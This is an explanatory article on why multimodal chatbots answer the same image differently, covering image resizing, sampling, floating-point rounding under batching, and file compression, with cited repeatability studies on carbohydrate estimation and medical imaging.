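# Why multimodal chatbots give different answers about the same image, and how to measure it

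## How does a chatbot turn an image and a question into an answer, and where can the answer change?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a product built around one. If a person uploads the same photograph twice and asks the same question, the two answers can differ. Often only the phrasing changes, but sometimes a number, name or recommendation changes too.

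The causes act at different points between the upload and the answer, so this section first follows one case through the system. The case is a photograph of a car park, 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, with 23 cars in it, and the question "How many cars are in this picture?" Counting is a fair test case because OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, warns developers that its models may give only approximate counts of the objects in an image. A *request* is everything that goes to the model for one answer (the image, the question, hidden instructions, earlier conversation and settings). A *run* is one answer to a request.

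### The photograph becomes a row of vectors

The model often works on a smaller picture than the one the camera saved, because the provider's software shrinks any image over a certain limit. The software then divides the image into small squares called patches. OpenAI's recent models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and the number of patches depends on a setting called "detail". On GPT-6 Astra, the car park photograph keeps its full size at "original" detail and comes to 120 × 68 = 8,160 patches. At "high" detail, the software scales it down to fit within 2,500 patches. At "low" detail, the software shrinks it to fit within 512 by 512 pixels, which leaves 512 by 288 pixels, or 144 patches. A car in the back row that was 60 pixels wide in the photograph is 8 pixels wide at "low" detail, a quarter of the width of one patch.

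Other providers follow the same scheme with different numbers. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels and a size limit that depends on the model. A picture with the same dimensions as the car park photo shrinks to 1,456 by 819 pixels on the standard tier and to 2,576 by 1,449 on Claude 4.7 and later models, so the later models get about three times as many patches (4,784 against 1,560). Smaller images can shrink too. In one of Anthropic's examples, an A4 page of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels shrinks to 924 by 1,307.

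An encoder, a neural network that works with the language model, then converts the patches into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that represent what the patches contain. The software also splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a vector. The model can then process the picture and the words as one sequence, which is why providers count images in tokens too. According to Google's *Media resolution*, a picture takes about 1,120 tokens by default on the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, and a developer can lower that to 280 or raise it to 2,240.

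Image preparation is therefore the first step that can make two answers differ. The patches differ if the person uploads the original file the first time and a screenshot the second, if the detail setting changes, or if a model with different limits handles the request.

### The rest of the request

The photograph's vectors are combined with text, much of which the user did not write. The *system prompt* comes first. It contains instructions and facts that the provider places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. Facts that the chatbot has stored about the user may follow, then the earlier turns of the conversation, and web pages if the product ran a search. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) call this whole sequence the model context. They point out that if anything in the context differs,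 the call has not been repeated under the same conditions, even if the question looked identical. Their tutorial covers text, but the point also applies to images, because an image is part of the same sequence.

Several causes of variation enter here. One is wording, since "How many cars are in this picture?" and "Count the cars" are different tokens. Another is the user's opinion, since a remark like "it looks like about 30 to me" becomes part of the model's input. User metadata, meaning information about the user or the file beyond the question, comes in through the system prompt or the stored facts. Time can also change the input, because a system prompt may include today's date and a search returns today's pages.

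OpenAI and Anthropic state that their models do not receive the metadata stored inside an image file, such as when and where the picture was taken. Those details could reach the model only if the app copied them into the text.

Asking twice in the same conversation changes the request. Anthropic notes that Claude has access to every image from earlier turns, so the second time, the context contains the car park image twice, along with the first question and answer. The model may simply repeat its first answer, or it may change it because being asked again suggested that the answer was wrong. Anyone who wants a true repeat should at least start a new conversation.

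### Scores, probabilities and one draw

From the whole sequence the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A higher score marks a more suitable next token. The software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, in which $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the *temperature*, the setting that controls how far the model departs from its most probable next token:

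$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose the first word of the answer about the car park can only be "About", with a score of 2.0, or "Counting", with a score of 1.0. At temperature 1 the two exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so "About" gets a probability of 0.73 and "Counting" 0.27. At temperature 0.2 the scores are divided by 0.2 before the exponential, which makes them 10 and 5, and the probabilities become 0.993 and 0.007. With the same model and the same scores, lowering the temperature reduces the share of answers that start with "Counting" from more than a quarter to less than one in a hundred.

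The software then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks "About" if the number is below 0.73 and "Counting" otherwise. It appends the chosen token to the sequence, the model computes new scores for the longer sequence, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

Because a chatbot chooses each word to fit the words before it, one early word can change the rest of the answer. If one run starts with "About", it will likely continue with a quick estimate, such as "About 20 cars." If another starts with "Counting", it will likely go row by row, as in "Counting each row, there are 8, 8 and 7, which makes 23." Both runs are working normally, but their different first words lead to different numbers.

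With these figures, two runs begin with different words 39 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and about 1.3 per cent of the time at 0.2. If an answer had 20 steps with candidates as close as these, a run at temperature 0.2 would take the top candidate at every step with a probability of only 87 per cent. This is a toy figure, because many steps in a real answer have one clear leading candidate, but the chance of a difference still grows with the length of the answer. This matters for so-called reasoning models, which generate a long intermediate text before the visible answer. Hydari and Iqbal note that this text is also generated token by token, and that differences between two such traces may come only from sampling over a longer chain.

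At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so software that accepts the value usually picks the highest-scoring token each time, which is called greedy decoding. This removes the random draw, but the answer can still change because the provider's hardware may compute slightly different scores for an identical request.

### Two meanings of "parameters", and who controls them

People who ask whether "the parameters" changed between two answers may mean the model's weights or its settings. In machine learning, the word usually refers to *weights*, the numbers (often billions) that training has adjusted and that turn the input sequence into scores. A given model version uses the same weights for every user and every request, and the weights change when the provider substitutes another version. In developer documentation, the word refers to *settings*, the values sent with a request,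 such as temperature, image resolution or reasoning effort (how much intermediate work the model does before it answers).

The standard advice for getting steady answers used to be to set the temperature to zero, but testers can no longer rely on that setting in several recent models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature from any request unless its reasoning effort is "none", an option GPT-6 Astra does not offer. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists temperature among the deprecated settings that developers should remove. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* says that model ignores any custom temperature, and OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, reports the same of Claude Opus 4.7. Ignoring the setting is worse for testers than returning an error message, because a developer who sets it to zero may believe that sampling is off.

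The main setting developers can still adjust is effort, which changes how much text the model generates before it answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash has three effort levels, with "medium" as the default, and GPT-6.1 Terra has six, from "none" to "max". Anthropic lets developers switch off Claude Opus 5's thinking, but only at an effort of "high" or below. None of these settings is a substitute for temperature, because the model still chooses each token by a random draw.

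Default settings can also affect the answer. If a developer leaves out OpenAI's detail setting, it defaults to "auto", which works like "original" on GPT-5.5 and like "high" on GPT-5.4, so a test that changes only the model's name may also change the image the model receives. The setting can also affect whether the model answers at all. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, an image of 6,000 by 6,000 pixels exceeds the limit on GPT-5.6 at "original" detail but fits after resizing at "high". Providers also change defaults for models already in use. In 2025, according to its *Release Notes*, Anthropic lowered the default for top-p, a setting that discards the least probable tokens before one is drawn, from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models, which slightly shortened the list of candidate tokens for developers who had never set it themselves.

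All of this applies to the API, the interface through which developers send requests to a model from their own software. Someone using the chatbot app writes the question, chooses the file, and may be able to pick a model or thinking mode, but the company controls the rest. The table shows what developers and app users can each keep constant.

| Cause of variation | Where it enters | Control in a chatbot app | Control through the programming interface |
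|---|---|---|---|
| Image preparation | Before the encoder | The file, but rarely the resizing | The file, and often the detail or resolution |
| Wording | The question | Full | Full |
| The user's stated opinion | The question and earlier turns | Full, if the user notices it | Full |
| User metadata | System prompt and stored facts | Partial | The developer decides what to include |
| Time | Dates, search results, server load | Only the moment of asking | Dates and search, but not server load |
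| Model version | The weights | At most a menu of names | A named version, where the provider keeps one fixed |
| Sampling | The draw of each token | None | Temperature, on some models only |
| Hardware | The computation of the scores | None | None, unless the developer runs the model |

### Repeatable, reproducible, accurate

If someone sends the car park photograph with the same question in ten new conversations and gets "21" every time, the chatbot is *repeatable*, meaning that its runs agree when the tester changes nothing. It is not *accurate*, because accuracy means agreement with the correct answer, which is 23. If the tester then rewrites the question as "Count the cars", sends that ten times, and gets "24" every time, each wording gives repeatable answers, but the answer is not *reproducible* across wordings. Reproducibility means agreement between runs when a stated condition changes.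 A claim of reproducibility has to name the condition, because a chatbot might give the same count on two different days but different counts to two different accounts.

Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, applied the same distinction, taken from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration, to medical diagnosis. They ran three language models on 518 examination questions and 90 rare-disease cases, 100 times with each of five prompts, for a total of 912,000 answers. Neither repeatability nor reproducibility correlated with diagnostic accuracy. The finding may not carry over to images in every detail, because the cases were text only, the models were older and only the prompt varied, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a consistent answer is correct.

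People don't always want consistent answers. A person who asks for a poem about the car park would probably be annoyed to get the same one each time, and greedy decoding, the most consistent method, is prone to repetitive text. Much of the variation in factual answers is also harmless: "There are 23 cars" and "I count 23" give the same information. Some changes in the question should change the answer. "How many cars could park here?" is about spaces. "How many vehicles are there?" is harder to classify. If there is a delivery van in the corner, the right answer to that question is 24, while the right answer to the original question is still 23. A tester who treated the two questions as paraphrases would record an inconsistency even though both answers were correct.

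## Why can an identical request get a different answer?

The most direct test of repeatability is to send the same request many times. In 2026, Tim Street, who runs the diabetes website Diabettech, did this with photos of meals for *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*. Many people with diabetes work out their insulin dose from the carbohydrate in a meal, and some apps now use a multimodal model to estimate that carbohydrate from a photo. Street sent each of 13 phone photos to each of four models about 500 times, for a total of 26,904 requests. He adapted the prompt from iAPS, an open-source system for automated insulin delivery, and set each model to its lowest available randomness.

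None of the four models gave the same estimate every time. Street measured the spread with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If a model's estimates for a meal average 40 g with a standard deviation of 4 g, the coefficient is 10 per cent. The table shows the median coefficient across the photos and the gap between a model's highest and lowest estimate for the same photo. The gap was converted to grams from Street's insulin figures at his ratio of one unit per 10 g.

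| Model | Median coefficient of variation | Median gap | Largest gap | Correlation of stated confidence with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 9 g | 136 g | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 23 g | 166 g | −0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 10.3% | 29 g | 162 g | −0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 47 g | 429 g | −0.14 |

The largest gap came from a photo of paella, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates ranged from 55 g to 484 g. That is a difference of 42.9 units of insulin, which Street calls a potential fatality. The size of the gap depends partly on the number of runs, because 500 runs will include extremes that five would probably miss. Two runs picked at random are usually much closer together. If the estimates follow a bell curve, two runs differ on average by about 1.1 standard deviations, so with a coefficient of variation of 11 per cent, two estimates for a 100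 g meal would typically be about 12 g apart. That is still more than a unit of insulin, and someone who asks the app only once can't see the difference.

Some estimates for a cheese sandwich were consistent but wrong. According to the packet, its two slices of bread contained 20 g of carbohydrate each, and cheese adds almost nothing, so the correct total was 40 g. Three of the models estimated about 28 g. Claude, one of the three, was about 12 g too low in all 510 runs, with a coefficient of variation of only 0.3 per cent. GPT-5.4 averaged 74 g, and its estimates varied a good deal. Some of the variation began with how the models identified the food. Gemini 3.1 Pro listed deli meat in 17.4 per cent of its runs, although the sandwich had none.

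The prompt also asked for a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each food item. The scores barely correlated with accuracy for any model, and Claude's average error was 17.3 g when its confidence was above 0.85 and 9.1 g when it was lower. Street therefore advises people to ask three to five times and look at the spread of answers. This would reveal most of the problem with the paella but none of the problem with the sandwich. It would also miss most rare errors, since a mistake that occurs in one run out of fifty has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in five runs.

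Street published the study himself as a preprint and said he was submitting it to the journal *Diabetologia*, so his figures had not yet been peer reviewed. He had strong reference values for only five of the 13 meals. He gives no temperature value in the article, and "lowest randomness" may have meant different things for different models. A reader also objected that he had not asked people to estimate the same meals. Street replied that people are inaccurate too but generally vary less, which may be true, but he did not test it. The spread among runs is the firmest part of the study because measuring it requires no reference value. It excludes any variation from photographing the same meal from another angle, since he sent the identical file each time.

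### Repeated runs on medical cases

Medical researchers have run similar tests with far fewer repeats. In *Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two older OpenAI models on 1,426 multiple-choice cases from the website Medscape, 917 of them with images. They ran the whole set five times. GPT-4o chose the correct answer all five times in 86.2 per cent of cases, and o1 did so in 90.7 per cent.

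Those percentages mix repeatability with accuracy, because a case counts against a model equally whether it picks the same wrong option five times or changes its answer. The team also counted the cases each model got right at least once, which were 90.3 per cent for GPT-4o and 95.6 per cent for o1. Subtracting the cases it got right every time leaves those it got right in only some runs, which were 4.1 per cent for GPT-4o and 4.9 per cent for o1. By that measure o1 was more accurate but no more consistent, although its agreement coefficient was higher (0.88 against 0.76). The models also ran at different temperatures, 0.1 for GPT-4o and the default of 1.0 for o1.

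GPT-4o was less consistent when it had to describe what it saw. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Ovarian Cancer Diagnosis via CT Imaging*, turned CT scans of ovarian masses into short videos, outlined each mass in red, and asked GPT-4o whether it was benign or malignant. When they repeated the request two weeks later for 50 patients, the diagnosis was the same for 45 (90 per cent). Two gynaecological oncologists then compared the model's descriptions of four features of each mass across the two runs. They put the agreement at about 80 per cent for three features and 72 per cent for the state of the cyst's walls. The researchers used the ChatGPT website, and OpenAI may have changed the model during those two weeks, so some of the differences may be due to that change rather than to variation between runs.

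Radiologists give a thyroid nodule points for features such as its margin and its brightness on ultrasound, and the total places it in one of five risk categories. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought reasoning in large language models for thyroid ultrasound interpretation*, asked four models to do this for 100 nodules, three times each. The models received written descriptions of the ultrasound findings, not the images, so the experiment tests only the step from findings to points and category. The table gives the percentage of nodules for which all three runs agreed on the point total and on the risk category.

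| Model | Same category | Same points total |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 93% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 79% |
| o3 | 88% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 18% |

### Why categories look steadier than quantities

DeepSeek-R1 repeated its category for two-thirds of the nodules but its points total for fewer than one in five, mainly because several totals lead to the same category. In this system, 4, 5 and 6 points all mean category 4, so a model could give each of those totals once in three runs and still look perfectly repeatable to someone who recorded only the category.

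Categories can hide variation in a model's answers, and how much they hide depends on where the boundary lies. Suppose a model's carbohydrate estimates for a meal average 50 g with a standard deviation of 5 g, and an app labels every meal above 60 g as "high". If the estimates follow a bell curve, only about 2 per cent of them exceed 60 g, and two runs get different labels less than 5 per cent of the time. If the boundary is 50 g instead, two runs get different labels half the time, even though the estimates vary just as much.

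Repeated answers are also more likely to match by chance when they are categories than when they are numbers. Two coin tosses between "benign" and "malignant" would agree half the time, so 90 per cent agreement on diagnoses is weaker evidence of consistency than 90 per cent agreement on numbers. The section on test design covers statistics that correct for chance. Two free descriptions of a cyst wall can't be expected to match word for word, so someone has to judge how similar they are, and those judgements also vary.

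The thyroid figures for Grok-3 and o3 show that models are not always more consistent on categories than on points. Grok-3 was equally consistent on both. o3 must have given at least two nodules the same total three times but changed the category, even though a fixed rule determines the category from the total. These results mostly show that categories are a coarser measure than quantities, which is a reason not to compare Jung's 86 per cent with Street's 11 per cent as if they measured the same thing. They do not show that models judge categories more reliably.

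### Sampling

The first cause of this variation is the random draw that picks each token, and a few draws can be enough to produce a wide spread. Suppose a model shown a photo of the paella has a 0.8 probability of describing one plateful and a 0.2 probability of describing the whole pan. About one run in five will then produce an estimate several times larger than the rest, and each of those estimates will follow sensibly from the words before it. Street does not say what caused the nearly ninefold spread for the paella, but a choice of this kind could explain it better than many small errors could.

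Software generates these pseudo-random draws from a starting number called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the same seed, applied to the same probabilities, selects the same tokens. A tester could therefore repeat a sampled run exactly, but only with a provider that accepts a seed and hardware that computes identical probabilities each time. Hosted services often don't produce identical probabilities.

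The effect shows up most clearly at temperature zero, where the model does not choose words at random. In 2025 Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested this setting by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the same text input 1,000 times. The answers came in 80 different versions, and the most common version appeared only 78 times (result reproduced in Lu, 2025, *Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*).

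### Rounding: when (a + b) + c differs from a + (b + c)

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, each small number disappears in turn:

$$(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 \;\rightarrow\; 1.00 + 0.004 \;\rightarrow\; 1.00$$

If it adds the two small numbers first, together they are large enough to count:

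$$1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) \;\rightarrow\; 1.00 + 0.008 \;\rightarrow\; 1.01$$

The same thing happens in binary inside a language model. Many models run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which is compact and fast but coarse. Just above 1, neighbouring values are 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If the computer instead adds the small numbers to 1.0 one at a time, the sum rounds down to 1.0 each time.

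FP32, a 32-bit format, gives the same total for these numbers in either order because it keeps 23 binary digits after the leading digit, while BF16 keeps seven. But even in FP32, adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in a different order changes the last binary digit of the total, as another of the team's examples shows.

### How other people's requests change the order of addition

Rounding follows fixed rules, so the same numbers added in the same order always give the same total. An identical request can get different scores only if something changes the order.

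The usual cause is other traffic on the server. Providers process many users' requests together, in a batch, because GPUs (the chips that run most large models) are most efficient when they process a lot of work at once. Computing a token's score involves sums of thousands of products. The GPU can split a long sum into pieces, add up the pieces in parallel and then combine the subtotals, and the software chooses the fastest split for the current workload. For example, it might add 4,096 products in one piece when the batch is large, but use four pieces of 1,024 when there is only one request, so that the whole chip is in use. Rounding then happens at different points in the sum, so the final score can differ in its last digits.

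So a person who sends the car park photograph twice may get slightly different scores because the server processed it alongside other requests the first time and with few or none the second. A system has *batch invariance* if a request's result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Ordinary serving software lacks this property, and the load on a public service changes from moment to moment and over the day.

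According to an analysis by He, quoted in Willison (2025), almost all hosted language models vary at temperature zero mainly because the load on them changes. The same explanation applies to models that run on ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips, so the problem is not specific to GPUs.

### From the last digit to another answer

Most of these tiny differences have no effect because the most probable token is well ahead of the next. They can change the answer when two tokens are almost equally probable. Yuan and colleagues give an example from the point where two runs of the same request diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In the other, "have" had 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. The software always chose the most probable token, so the first answer continued with "know" and the second with "have".

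It is possible to work out how large the underlying difference was. At a temperature of 1, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \exp(z_1 - z_2), \qquad z_1 - z_2 = \ln\frac{49.75}{43.91} \approx 0.125$$

In BF16, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart. In the other run the gap was practically zero. The figures are therefore consistent with the score for "know" being one rounding step lower and everything else staying the same.

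A fixed seed would not have helped, because the same random number can select different words in the two runs. Suppose the software is sampling and draws 0.48 both times. "Know" occupies the bottom of the range from 0 to 1, and "have" comes next. In the first run, "know" extends up to 0.4975, so the draw selects "know". In the second run, it extends only to 0.4664, so the draw selects "have".

From then on the two answers can diverge, as they do after a different draw. If the near-tie is between "plate" and "pan", or between "21" and "23" at the end of a count, one rounding step is enough to change the answer to the user's question. More often it changes the wording early on, and the answers may or may not converge again.

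### Two experiments on the size of the effect

Yuan and colleagues measured how often this happens without sampling. They ran four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights at temperature zero on text-only mathematics and programming problems. They varied only the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32), which gave 12 runtime configurations. They tested these in BF16, in FP32 and in FP16, a 16-bit format with more digits than BF16.

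One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, generates long reasoning before its answer. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it produced diverging texts for over 90 per cent of the problems in BF16, but for only 2.2 per cent in FP32. Yet its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point. So either most of the diverging texts reached the same answer, or the gains and losses in correct answers cancelled out.

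On AIME'24, a mathematics competition, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a standard deviation of 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. Length made a clear difference, since a longer text contains more near-ties. The reasoning model's answers on AIME'24 varied in length by around 9,000 tokens. Those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write out long reasoning, varied by about 200 tokens, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.71 points.

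In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities change when the same question is run repeatedly. They ran each of ten examination questions 50 times alongside other, randomly chosen questions, and recorded the ten most probable tokens at every step until the runs diverged. They repeated this with four open models, four types of chip and batches of 2 to 16. About 90 per cent of the probabilities changed by less than 0.01 per cent over the 50 runs, and roughly 1 per cent changed by as much as 5 per cent.

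That sounds reassuring, but most of those ten candidates had almost no probability to begin with and so had little room to move. The variation was substantial for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8. Fu and colleagues trace this to the softmax formula. With two candidates, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between their scores changes the probability by roughly

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

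A change of 0.1 shifts $p$ by 2.5 percentage points when $p$ is 0.5, but by only 0.1 of a point when $p$ is 0.99. The arithmetic is equally noisy in both cases, but the noise affects the answer only when $p$ is near 0.5. This also explains why the four models behaved similarly in the experiment. The team suggests that testers might one day estimate a model's instability from the probabilities in a single run, although providers would have to disclose them.

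Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. However, they measured slightly different things. Fu and colleagues changed the other questions in a batch of fixed size on one GPU, while Yuan and colleagues compared results across different numbers of GPUs. For now, it is safer to say that the batch matters than to say whether larger batches increase or reduce variation.

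Neither experiment included images. The mechanism should also apply to them, because vectors from a photograph pass through the same kind of arithmetic as vectors from words. But neither experiment measured how large the effect is when a chatbot counts cars or estimates carbohydrates from a photograph, and both used models far smaller than those behind the main commercial products.

### Does rounding alone explain the variation?

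An identical request can get a different answer because rounding makes the result depend on the order in which numbers are added, and that order changes with the batch. Removing either the rounding or the changes in the batch would largely eliminate this source of variation. If the server processed exactly the same batch twice, it would normally get exactly the same scores. A summary of He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's user forum lists as the common misconception the idea that rounding varies because the GPU runs thousands of small calculations at once and adds their results in the unpredictable order in which they finish. This does happen in atomic adds, where parallel calculations add to a shared total whenever they are ready, but according to the passages Willison quotes, the calculation of a next token usually contains no such operation.

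There is even less reason to think that rounding explains the variation in ordinary chatbot use, because a chatbot normally samples. The probabilities for "know" and "have" allow a rough comparison. Rounding moved the probability of "know" by about 3 percentage points, while two independent draws from the first run's probabilities would give different words 56 per cent of the time, even with no rounding difference. For someone who uses an app at its normal settings, sampling is probably a much larger cause than rounding, which mostly matters to testers who believe they have switched the randomness off.

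Sampling and rounding also interact, as Yuan and colleagues' experiments suggest. They repeated AIME'24 at a temperature of 0.7 under six configurations and compared the average scores. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in FP32, the averages did not vary, as one would expect if the same seeds and probabilities produced the same draws. In BF16, they had a standard deviation of 0.7 points with 16 runs per problem. The pattern was less consistent for the reasoning models, one of which varied more in FP32 than in BF16 when the team used 64 runs.

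Other parts of a hosted service can change the scores by more than a rounding step. Hydari and Iqbal mention the routing of requests to different servers and load effects in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. If a busy sub-network reaches its limit, the software may send the token elsewhere or skip a step, so different parts of the model process the token. An outsider cannot separate these effects from rounding by looking at the answers. Street had no control over the servers, so his figures of 2.4 to 11.0 per cent combine the effects of any remaining sampling with those of everything that happened in the data centre.

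### What batch-invariant serving achieves and costs

Engineers can prevent differences caused by the changing order of addition by keeping that order constant. A batch-invariant program adds up each request's numbers in the same sequence, however many requests the server is handling. Thinking Machines Lab published code that does this, and two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have deterministic modes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that such systems produce answers identical to the last bit across repeated runs, even when the batch changes.

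This method is slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest split for each batch. Joshi and colleagues describe the remaining slowdown in vLLM and SGLang as noticeable but don't quantify it. The alternative, computing in FP32, doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16, according to Yuan and colleagues. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34 per cent less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4 per cent.

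Higher precision makes near-ties less likely to flip for any reason, including a move to another type of GPU, but some may still flip. Batch invariance guarantees that none will, as long as the hardware, software and model stay the same. Only whoever runs the model can make either change.

Joshi and colleagues argue that providers should not aim for a single fixed answer, because a language model produces a range of possible answers with different probabilities and a fixed answer hides that range. A model that looks safe in one deterministic run may still give a dangerous answer in a small share of sampled runs. Some methods also depend on variation. For example, one method samples several solutions to a mathematics problem and takes the most common result, which is often more accurate than a single attempt. They think providers should aim to keep the distribution of answers and their meaning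 stable, while letting the wording vary.

This is a strong argument against testing a model with one greedy run, and Street's results support it, since he would have learned very little from a single estimate of the paella. It is a much weaker argument against batch invariance, because a server that computes the same probabilities every time can still sample from them. Joshi and colleagues grant that bit-for-bit repetition is extremely valuable for debugging and for some scientific audits. With batch-invariant serving, Street could have sent the paella photo 500 times with one fixed seed and received the same number every time, or used 500 different seeds to see the model's own spread without any influence from other people's traffic.

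## Is it still the same image when it reaches the model?

Tim Street's carbohydrate study used identical files, but someone using a chatbot at home can easily upload a photo one day and a screenshot of it the next without thinking of them as different images.

If two files match byte for byte, any difference between the answers must come from sampling, the server or another part of the request. A tester can confirm the match with a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents. Only a comparison using identical files tests repeatability. A screenshot, a re-saved JPEG or a copy from a messaging app may look the same to a person, but its pixels differ, so it tests reproducibility across versions of the file. A new photo of the same scene tests reproducibility across photos, and a different answer may be correct because another angle can show a car that was hidden in the first photo.

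### What happens to the file on the way

The first change can happen before the file leaves the phone, because apps often compress photos to save data, usually as JPEGs. JPEG divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones most heavily. Small print consists mostly of fine patterns, so it degrades before large shapes do, and saving the file again can degrade it further. Anthropic warns developers that compression can make its models perform worse, especially after several passes, and advises them to inspect the images they actually send.

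App users usually can't do that. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* says that ChatGPT accepts images of up to 20 MB and resizes them before analysis, but it doesn't give the new size. One user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *File Uploads via “+” Are Sending Low-Resolution Thumbnails Instead of Original Files*, that the app had begun to send a small preview instead of the original, which broke document reading and QR codes. The report is unconfirmed, but a change like that would alter answers without any sign of it in the chat.

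The provider's software then resizes the image to fit the model's limits. Most current OpenAI models use the 32-pixel patches from the car park example, but GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 use larger squares called tiles. For these two models, according to OpenAI, the software first fits the image into a square of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels. It then shrinks the image if the shorter side is still over 768 pixels, and covers the result with tiles of 512 by 512 pixels.

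### Can the model still read the small print?

Suppose someone photographs the back of a cereal box and asks how much sugar there is in 100 g. The photo is 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, a common size for a phone camera. In the nutrition table, the digits are 30 pixels tall and the decimal point in "3.8 g" is 4 pixels wide. The providers' rules give these sizes after resizing:

| Model and detail setting | Image size in pixels | Height of the digits | Width of the decimal point |
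|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" or "auto" | 4,000 × 3,000 | 30 | 4 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,212 × 1,659 | 17 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4, "low" | 2,048 × 1,536 | 15 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4, "high" or "auto" | about 1,830 × 1,370 | 14 | 1.8 |
| Claude, standard tier | 1,269 × 952 | 10 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, "high" or "auto" | 1,024 × 768 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512 × 384 | 4 | 0.5 |

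A classic dot-matrix display draws a capital letter on a grid 7 pixels tall, but a letter in a photo needs more pixels because its edges blur. Digits at least 14 pixels tall should therefore be readable. At 8 to 10 pixels they are borderline, and a 3 could pass for an 8. At 4 pixels they are illegible. The decimal point may be lost before the digits are, because once it is only about a pixel wide, resizing blends it into the background. The model may then read 3.8 g as 38 g. These are estimates of how much detail survives, and nobody has tested the models on this photo. They are consistent with OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding*, which names small email and phone fields as the kind of detail that tends to degrade first.

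The names of the settings don't reliably indicate how large the image will be. On GPT-5.4, "low" detail leaves this photo larger than "high" does, because "low" has a higher patch limit. Saving the photo as a PDF could also reduce its detail on Gemini 3 and 4 models, because Google by default allots half as many tokens to PDF input as to an image.

Cropping can help more than any of these settings. If the person crops the photo to the nutrition table, say 1,000 by 750 pixels, the digits stay 30 pixels tall under every setting listed except the last, where they are still 15 pixels tall. But the crop has to include the column headings, or the model may give the sugar per serving instead of per 100 g.

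Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that switching to a Claude model with different limits can bring image resizing back unnoticed. Developers can prevent this by setting "oversized_image" to "error", which makes the software reject an image that is too large and report the largest size that fits. Sending the image file is also safer than sending a web address, since the website may replace the image between runs.

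### When two versions look the same to a person

The *flip rate* is the share of answers that change after a given alteration. Testers should compare it with the share that change when they alter nothing.

In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested changes similar to those from a screenshot or a slight crop. They shifted images sideways by up to 16 pixels, added or trimmed up to 16 pixels at the edges, and shrank images to 90 per cent of their size. On 560 images, shrinking changed 8 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and 6 per cent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. The sideways shifts changed 8 per cent of GPT-4o's answers on average, and at least one of the eight shifts changed its answer for 19 per cent of the images.

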